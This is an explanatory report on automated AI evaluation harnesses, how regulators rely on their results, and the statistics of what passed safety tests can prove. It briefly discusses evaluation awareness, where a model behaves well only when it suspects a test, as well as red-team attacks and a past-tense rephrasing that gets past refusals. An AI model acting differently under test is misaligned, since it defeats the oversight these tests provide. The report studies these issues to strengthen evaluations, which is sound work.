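# Evaluation Harnesses and AI Assurance: Does More Automated Evidence Give More Assurance?

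## How automated evaluations become evidence for governance

An AI evaluation is a test or measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it, companies run them to choose between products, and regulators have begun to ask for the results. Much of this testing is now automated, with a program rather than a person scoring each answer. Organisations then use the scores to justify decisions, such as releasing a model or letting it talk to customers. Because automated tests cost little to run, an organisation can collect a large number of scores to support a decision, but it is less clear whether more scores should increase confidence in that decision.

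Suppose an online retailer wants a language model to answer customers who ask for refunds. Its policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery if the goods are unused. Before release, the retailer's engineers collect 400 customer messages and write down what the policy requires for each one. They decide that a reply passes if it grants or refuses the refund as the policy requires. The messages and this scoring rule together form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

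The engineers still need an evaluation harness, which is software that sends the 400 messages to the model, collects the replies, scores them and reports the result. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the benchmark as the "what" of a test and the harness as the "how", and points out that either can be sound while the other is faulty. Well-known harnesses include the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

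The harness includes an automated grader, a program that decides whether a reply passes. If the model must end each reply with "approve" or "refuse", the grader can be a line of code that compares that word with the right answer. Judging whether a reply was polite, or hinted at a refund the model should not have promised, requires interpreting the text, so the engineers would probably use a second language model with written marking instructions.

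"Harness" also has another meaning, which causes much confusion. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the word for the structure around a model that lets it carry out a task: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. In the retailer's case, this would be the instructions containing the refund policy, the tool that looks up an order, and the code that transfers an angry customer to a human. Its usual name in this report is the agent harness. It is part of the system being tested, whereas the evaluation harness is measuring equipment. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, uses both. According to OpenAI, METR runs its agents inside a small set of reusable "scaffolds" (agent harnesses), and when it moved its testing infrastructure from the Vivaria framework to Inspect (a change of evaluation harness), it reported the switch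 and retested models. Otherwise, a change in the equipment might have been mistaken for a change in the models.

Testing is meant to help produce assurance, which is justified confidence, open to outside scrutiny, that a stated claim about a system is true. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes one purpose of evaluation as checking whether a system performs as claimed, within its stated limitations. An evaluation supplies only part of the answer. OpenAI reserves the word "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of how the developer works.

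### One run, from set-up to report

Zhao and colleagues studied 57 harnesses to find out what they do. All were public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least 500 stars and recent activity. The researchers read the documentation, ran some components, and sorted the steps a user takes into five stages: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting.

To provision the harness, the retailer's engineers install it and give it a key to the model provider's servers. Users can install all 57 harnesses from source code, but only 12 come as a container, a sealed package that recreates the same software environment on any machine. A container would help an outsider repeat the retailer's test.

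In the specification stage, the engineers name the exact model version and its settings, point the harness to the file of 400 messages, and supply the correct decisions along with any marking instructions for a grading model. Of the 57 harnesses in the study, 91.2% can load a prepared dataset and reference answers, and 61.4% let the user set up a grading model. Only four can draw test inputs from real user traffic, so a retailer that wanted to test on last month's complaints would usually have to build the tools to capture and replay them itself.

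The next step is execution, in which the harness sends the messages and stores the replies. It typically does this as a batch, with one reply to each message, and nearly all harnesses (94.7%) can do so. Customer service conversations seldom end after one reply, because the customer may object, remember the delivery date differently, or turn out to be asking about another order. Testing that kind of exchange requires an interactive loop with a simulated customer, which 31.6% of the harnesses support.

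In the next stage, assessment, the grader marks each reply and the harness adds up the marks. Suppose 388 of the 400 replies pass, a score of 97%. Almost every harness (96.5%) can compute an average like this, but only 22.8% can attach a measure of uncertainty to it. With most harnesses, the retailer would get no estimate of how much the score might change on a second run or with 400 different messages.

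Harnesses support reporting less than any other stage. Fewer than half can produce a dashboard, and 8.8% can raise an alert when a score drops between runs. The retailer's engineers would probably write a one-page summary themselves, with the model's name, the number of tests and the score. The manager who approves the release may see only this summary.

These percentages reflect what the tools support rather than how people use them, and the sample excludes the private software inside large AI companies. They still give a fair idea of the evidence these tools produce most easily, which is scores averaged over single replies to prepared questions, without error bars.

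### Why there is so much of it

Human labour used to be the expensive part of this procedure, because somebody had to write the questions, play the customer and read the replies. A language model can now do each of these jobs. An engineer at the retailer could ask one model for 2,000 variations on a refund complaint, have another play an impatient customer for ten turns, and have a third mark the transcripts. A person who needs three minutes per transcript would take 100 hours to read all 2,000. A grading model could finish overnight, and repeat the work each time somebody changes a line in the assistant's instructions.

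Official bodies recommend automation partly for this reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the AI testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* gives scale and consistency as the main advantages of automation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

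People still make some tests by hand. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends, which it built with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated its 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Producing 600 questions is a lot of work for chemists but almost none for a language model, so a large number of tests is no longer a sign of care, as it was when every test took somebody an hour.

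The International Network also warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score, and may end up measuring a convenient proxy instead of the quality they wanted to measure. The retailer can easily check whether a refund decision matched the policy. It is much harder to check automatically whether the customer understood the decision, so the retailer may end up leaving that question out. The Network advises comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

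### Who relies on it

The European Union makes the firmest demand for evaluation evidence. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

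In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two grades of testing. Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. The code gives automated evaluations as an example of these lighter tests, which need not meet the quality requirements in its Appendix 3. Before a model goes on the market, signatories must complete a full risk assessment, in which model evaluation is one of five elements of the analysis. The others are background information that does not depend on the model, modelling of the risk, an estimate of its size, and monitoring after release. Automated scores therefore have a definite but fairly modest place in the code.

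Appendix 3 is stricter. The International Network notes that it requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. It also covers elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance or worst behaviour a system can produce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement as obliging signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, matched to both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. A companion document, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), states that qualified independent evaluators must assess the model unless it is demonstrably as safe as an existing one, or the company has made reasonable efforts to find such evaluators and failed.

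Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the binding duties behind the voluntary code. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. The requests covered independent external evaluation, among other subjects. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. A company that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

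American practice relies on guidance and promises. NIST released *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March; its page still lists the document as a draft. It is written for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI, and NIST hopes that better evaluation reports will inform purchasing. The draft focuses on model capabilities. In a comment on it, Princeton University researchers objected that evaluating accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and urged NIST to give reliability equal standing. A model that usually gets the retailer's refunds right could still be unreliable if it gives the same customer different answers on Monday and Tuesday.

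US agencies already plan to use such evidence. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 agreement under which NIST helps the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work. In August NIST published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on testing whole AI systems against an organisation's own goals. It focuses more on real-world impact than on model scores, and its comment period closed on 6 October.

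In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that President Trump unveiled after meeting AI company leaders. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. No regulator enforces these pledges. Meta and NVIDIA are not on the Commission's list of signatories to the European code, so this kind of commitment is newer for them.

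Britain has treated assurance as an industry to build. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (3 September 2025) describes assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and thought that value could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. The government website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. It is best read as a record of that government's plans, and it does not require companies to test anything.

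### From a score to a decision

All of these arrangements depend on a chain of inferences that people seldom write out in full. The retailer's would go roughly as follows. The model passed 388 of 400 tests, so it applies the refund policy correctly about 97% of the time. The assistant on the retailer's website will therefore rarely give a customer the wrong decision, so the retailer should release it on Monday.

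Going from the score to a claim about the model already assumes a lot: that the 400 messages resemble refund requests in general, that the grader marks them correctly, and that the test measures what the engineers think it measures (its construct validity). But the claim stays close to the data, and it is natural to expect more tests to help.

Moving from the model to the deployed system is a different kind of step because it changes what the claim is about. The live assistant has an order database with some delivery dates missing, and real customers, a few of whom will push hard for money they are not owed. If the engineers tested the model without its agent harness, they have not tested the assistant. The European safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues applies to models, not AI systems, yet they accept that a risk assessment should consider the system's architecture and the other software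 around the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test set-up was meant to support and how closely the tested system resembles the one the claim is about.

The last step, from the system to the decision, requires somebody to decide how much harm is acceptable, which no test can settle. If the 97% holds exactly in use and the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month, it will get 300 of them wrong. The retailer may well accept these errors if they are small refunds to people who wrote in a day late, but 300 a month could be far too many if they are refusals of refunds that the law guarantees. The European code makes this decision a separate commitment, under which signatories set criteria for acceptable risk in their safety frameworks and judge the results of their analysis against them. A safety case, a structured argument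 that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is one way to write down the whole chain. The guidance from the International Network, by contrast, ends once the evaluator has a debugged run and expressly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

The scores still have value despite these limits, and the people who produce them agree. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it was run. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. These views are compatible because a test can be informative about one claim and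 provide almost no evidence about another.

Whether more evidence strengthens any one of these steps depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose the retailer's engineers have one weekend left before the release. They could run another 40,000 model-written messages, which would measure the score more precisely. They could replay 400 real conversations through the complete assistant, including its database, and learn something about the system customers will use. Or one of them could read the twelve failures and perhaps find that every one was a refund the law required.

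## How much a passed test can prove: the statistics

Twelve failures in 400 tests are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.6% to 5.2%. The retailer's 40,000 extra messages would narrow that range to about 0.2 percentage points either side of 3%, if the messages were independent and the failure rate stayed at 3%. Much safety testing, though, looks for something rarer than a botched refund, and the hoped-for result is no failures at all.

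### No failures in n tests

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and that the tests are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of the next. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the solution of

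(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. If it refused all of 100,000 prompts, the bound would fall to 0.003%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could still fail 30 times a day.

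The 95% describes the method, which over many such tests would give an upper bound below the true failure rate at most one time in 20. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a lower limit of zero when a test finds no harmful outputs. A clean run therefore cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than 3/n.

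### How far a clean run should move an opinion

An upper bound tells the retailer how bad things could be, but not how much a clean run should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the system fails at an unacceptable rate p_u, and under the other it fails at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the probability of seeing it from the unsafe system divided by the probability of seeing it from the safe one:

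[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Passing all 520 prompts in a test is only weak evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A system with the higher rate would pass them all 59% of the time and one with the lower rate 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. The change is small because, over 520 prompts, the worse system produces on average only about a quarter of a failure more than the better one, so a clean run would not be surprising from either.

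Using more prompts helps, and Kaur's formula can be used to calculate in advance how many are needed. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that the safer system fails half as often as the other and that the tests are independent.

| What a clean run should achieve | Higher rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 tests | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
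| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Which row matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs the hundredfold cut. That takes 915 prompts for a harm that occurs once in 100 uses, and more than 92,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

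Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can move the odds within a given testing budget. Rescoring or averaging the same replies in a new way cannot raise it. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests, and a clean run must at least halve the odds, no feasible benchmark can certify safety for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because good estimates of those rates do not exist. Where a harm may be that rare, she advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other evidence.

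A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline replies as failures raises the failure rate, so fewer tests are needed. A run with no failures then supports a claim about borderline replies as well as clear failures, which may be what the developer wanted anyway.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

For the 520-prompt test, Kaur finds that one failure is stronger evidence than a run with no failures only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.13%. At 0.1%, one failure multiplies the odds of the unsafe hypothesis by 1.54, a bigger shift than the 0.77 from a run with no failures. At 0.01%, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a run with no failures, measured on a logarithmic scale. Above 0.13%, a run with no failures is the stronger evidence, and at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much as one failure.

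That last comparison is easy to misread, because at 1% both results count in the system's favour. A system that fails on 1% of prompts should produce about five failures in 520, and one that fails on 0.5% should produce two or three, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. On Kaur's formulas, a single failure counts against the system only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. It counts against the system, but less strongly than a run with no failures counts in its favour, only when the higher rate is in the fairly narrow band between 0.13% and 0.27%.

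These statistics concern how often a system fails. One reproduced example is almost enough to show that a model can produce a dangerous output at all, provided the scoring rarely gives false positives. A test with no failures is very weak evidence that the model can't, because a model with a rare dangerous ability would probably have passed too.

### Better tests instead of more tests

So far the tests have been fixed lists of prompts. Kaur's formula also covers a skilled attacker who adapts to what the system does. If q₁ is the probability that the testing procedure produces a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ is the same probability for a safe one, then a clean result from one attempt has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

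The retailer might hire someone to spend an afternoon trying to talk the assistant into a refund it should refuse. If such testers succeed against 90% of badly built assistants (q₁) and 10% of sound ones (q₀), then a tester's failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9 and cuts the odds of a bad assistant ninefold. A fixed benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to do the same. But if the tester is so persuasive that 90% of sound assistants give in too, the ratio is 1, and the retailer learns nothing from a failure about which kind of assistant it has. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why Kaur objects to reporting only the "attack success rate", which gives q₁ without q₀.

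The afternoon counts as only one test, even if the tester sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies before it. Someone also has to measure q₁ by running the same procedure on a model that definitely has the weakness. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds a further problem, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will be harder to catch than the model used to measure q₁.

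Another technique makes rare failures more common, then corrects for the change when estimating their rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely. They sampled replies from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The weighted average estimates the original model's harm rate for a given request. The method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary replies with no failures would support only an upper bound of 0.6%, or 60 in 10,000.

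This method gets around the 3/n limit, but it has limitations. It needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per request, too few to check the method at much lower rates. The method also gives a separate estimate for each request, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could shift the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. They use another statistical model to extend the estimates to untested requests.

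The same experiments show a weakness in the usual practice of collecting one reply per prompt. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when the researchers took its single most probable reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The number of replies can also change how models compare, since Llama did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on a single reply but worse after 10,000. Neither the 1.6% nor the 74% describes the risk alone, because the first misses rare failures and the second counts a request as failed even if only one of its 10,000 replies was harmful.

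### How existing benchmarks measure up

Kaur applied the formulas to eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items. She assumed harm rates based on published estimates, and the only information she used about each suite was its size. The audit therefore shows how much suites of that size can prove, not the quality of their questions. It also uses one scale for rather different tests, such as XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, which is multiple choice.

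Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect common harms reliably. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests, and each of the seven has at least that many. None of the eight is large enough to detect a 0.1% failure rate as reliably. A model with that rate would still pass every test 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

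Comparing two models is harder. Suppose a developer's new version has halved a 1% harm rate. The chance that a test will detect this improvement, called the test's power, ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench. With AdvBench's 520 prompts it is 23%, so the developer would probably be unable to show the improvement. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

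A large enough sample satisfies only one of Kaur's three conditions, statistical sufficiency. The second, distributional validity, requires the test inputs to represent the inputs the system will receive in use, which is the reason for testing on real traffic. The third, structural generalisation, requires that passing reflect a property of the system that holds beyond the wording of the tests. A model does not meet this condition if it refuses a harmful request but answers it when it is rephrased in the past tense.

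Running more tests fixes neither problem. If all of the retailer's test messages are in English and the assistant mishandles Polish, a million tests without a failure put no limit on the failure rate among Polish customers. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the gap does not show that the benchmark prompts differ greatly from what attackers send.

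### When 100,000 tests count as 1,000

The figures so far hold only if the tests are independent, and automatically generated tests seldom are. Suppose an engineer asks a model for 100,000 test prompts and gets 500 templates with 200 variants each. One template might be a message from a customer whose parcel arrived late, with the names, products and dates changed each time. If the assistant handles one of these messages correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the second variant adds less information than the first, and the two-hundredth adds very little.

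Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, and Kaur adopts it. Let m be the number of variants per template and ρ the correlation between results within a template. At ρ = 0, two variants of one template are no more alike than two unrelated prompts, and at ρ = 1 they always pass or fail together. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent tests that would carry the same information, is

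n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. Dividing 100,000 by 100.5 gives about 995 effective tests. The rule of three then gives a bound on the failure rate of about 0.3% instead of 0.003%. At a million conversations a day, the clean run would be compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day instead of 30.

This is an approximation, because the correction describes how clustering affects the variance of an average and was not meant for use in the rule of three. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives every template its own failure rate and draws those rates from a common distribution. With the same numbers, 200 variants count as about six independent prompts under that model, compared with two under the simple formula, and the bound is near 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day. The two methods' bounds differ by a factor of three, but both are far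 above the 30 failures a day calculated from the raw count.

By the same formula, adding templates helps far more than adding variants. Doubling the variants to 400 per template gives 200,000 prompts but raises the effective sample only from about 995 to 998. Keeping the total at 100,000 prompts but spreading them over 1,000 templates raises it to about 1,980. Unfortunately, variants are the easiest thing for a language model to produce, while a new template may require somebody to think of a situation that nobody had considered.

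When every test passes, the engineers cannot estimate ρ from that run, because the results don't vary within or between templates. They would need an earlier run with some failures, or a deliberately pessimistic guess. The most pessimistic guess is ρ = 1, which makes the 100,000 prompts equivalent to 500 tests and gives a bound of 0.6%.

Even published results that give exact counts can be hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five replies to each prompt. The figure is a valid rate per prompt, but users receive individual replies, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per reply. In nine public documents from leading developers, she found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator,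 and no information on how far results depended on one another.

### Does a steady record count for more?

Engineers who run these systems often trust a record over time more than a single result. In *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) regard one passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence. They recommend continuous testing partly because a provider can update a model without telling its customers.

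The pattern is stronger evidence if the messages change from week to week. Suppose the retailer fixes its twelve failures and then runs 400 tests a week for twelve weeks without another failure. If each week's messages are new and drawn independently from real customer traffic, it has 4,800 tests and a bound of about 0.06%. If it runs the same 400 messages every week and the assistant nearly always repeats its decisions, the twelve weeks provide little more evidence than the first 400 tests, and the bound is still about 0.75%. Even that bound is too optimistic if the engineers adjusted the assistant until it passed those same messages.

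Pooling the weeks also assumes that the system stayed the same. If the provider replaced the model in week ten, the first nine weeks of results are for a model that customers no longer use. Repeating a fixed set of messages still makes a sudden change easy to notice, so the repeated runs are strong evidence of stability. Showing that the failure rate is low requires fresh inputs. The rate may also be steady without being low, since twelve steady weeks at 97% would be strong evidence that the assistant gets about 3% of refunds wrong.

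### The limit that aircraft engineers reached

Reliability engineers faced the same arithmetic in the early 1990s, when airliners were moving to computerized flight controls. The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that software met this requirement.

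They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no prior opinion about it. The probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so 1,000 hours without failure give only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer with prior beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but it then depends mostly on those beliefs. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million before testing starts.

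Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the faults that occur most often tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also considered combining test results with a developer's good record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. That is useful support for an ordinary claim, but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

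In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. The one exception they allow is a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly, which may need far less time. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough.

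Language models partly fit that exception, since an evaluation harness can run thousands of conversations at once. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and at most one catastrophic reply a year is acceptable. Putting the 95% upper bound at that rate would take about 1.1 billion tests without a catastrophic reply. There might be enough computing power to run them, but it would be harder to find that many realistic and independent conversations, because a generator given 500 templates yields the equivalent of roughly a thousand.

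The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If the refund assistant wrongly approves one request in 1,000, and a second model misses one bad approval in 1,000, an independent pair would wrongly approve only one request in a million. But two models may well be confused by the same message. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Modest testing cannot establish independence. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a million for the retailer's pair, the engineers would have to test the pair together about three million times.

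One response is to design the system so that it does not need such extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate protection. The retailer could similarly send every refund above £200 to a person. The failure rate that its tests can support might then be low enough for the remaining refunds.

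### How good results can lower confidence

All the calculations above assume that a pass means the system behaved correctly. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, dropped that assumption and got some odd results. They modelled an assessor who must judge whether a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The assessor has two "legs", or separate lines of evidence. One is testing, in which an "oracle" decides whether each output is right, and the other is a formal proof that the software matches its written specification. Both the oracle and the specification may be faulty, and a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely.

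In one example, the assessor's confidence in the system falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

This happens because the assessor expected a sound system to fail about four times in 10,000 demands, a rate well within the claim but high enough to produce about seven failures in a test of this length. If the specification and oracle were correct, the chance of seeing no failures was roughly 0.7%. The assessor had also allowed about a 0.6% chance that the oracle was faulty, and Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle passes everything. After a test with no failures, the two explanations are almost equally likely, so the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and in this model systems built to a faulty specification are usually bad.

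Something similar could happen to the retailer if its engineers misread the policy and think the 30 days run from the order, not the delivery. If they put that mistake into both the assistant's instructions and the answer key, the assistant would pass test after test while wrongly refusing customers whose parcels arrived late. If the engineers had expected a few failures among thousands of difficult messages, a perfect score should prompt them to recheck the answer key.

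A second leg can lower confidence in the same way. In another of their examples, confidence starts at 80%. Testing alone raises it to 99.96%, and the proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The assessor thought the software was very unlikely to be perfect, and so expected the proof to fail if the specification was right. If the specification is wrong, the proof is assumed always to succeed. Adding a successful proof to the successful tests therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. The tests offer little reassurance against this, because if the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably faulty too.

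Littlewood and Wright found these cases through a computer search of possible beliefs, and they doubt that real experts would hold some of those beliefs. They take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. In a more plausible example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a considerable improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

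Dependence between tests can cause the same reversal even without a faulty oracle. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled an assessor who suspects that failures come in clusters. In some of their scenarios, a clean run gives less confidence than a run with some failures. A long clean run may mean that the system rarely fails, or that it has not yet reached a cluster of failures, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against the second explanation. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from a long test, because favourable results eventually lower confidence further. In an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they warn that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case,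 lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

By Kaur's likelihood ratio, a perfect score lowers confidence if a bad system, or a broken test of one, is more likely to produce it than a good system tested properly. The retailer can check part of this before the weekend is over. Somebody outside the team could reread the refund policy, write 20 replies that plainly break it, and mix them with the assistant's own. If the grader passes those too, the 388 passes are much weaker evidence than they seemed.

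## Reviews of the tests: validity, faults and coverage

Evaluators can check a test by mixing known bad replies into a run. Researchers have made similar checks on published benchmarks, the harnesses that run them, and the records of individual runs. Many of the faults they found would remain no matter how many tests an evaluator ran.

### What a benchmark score stands for

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well developers of language-model benchmarks justify what they claim to measure. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A small language model then screened out papers that did not fit, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

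The reviewers recorded what each benchmark's authors wanted to measure, what task they gave the model, how they scored it and what they claimed from the result. Most authors (78.2%) defined the quality they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed definition, so two benchmarks for it could rank the same models differently.

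Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available. Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, students sit the AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it performs on problems with larger numbers.

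Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did appeared in 53.4%, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The last figure matters most to somebody deciding whether to release a system, because without such a comparison they can only guess whether the test results will hold in use.

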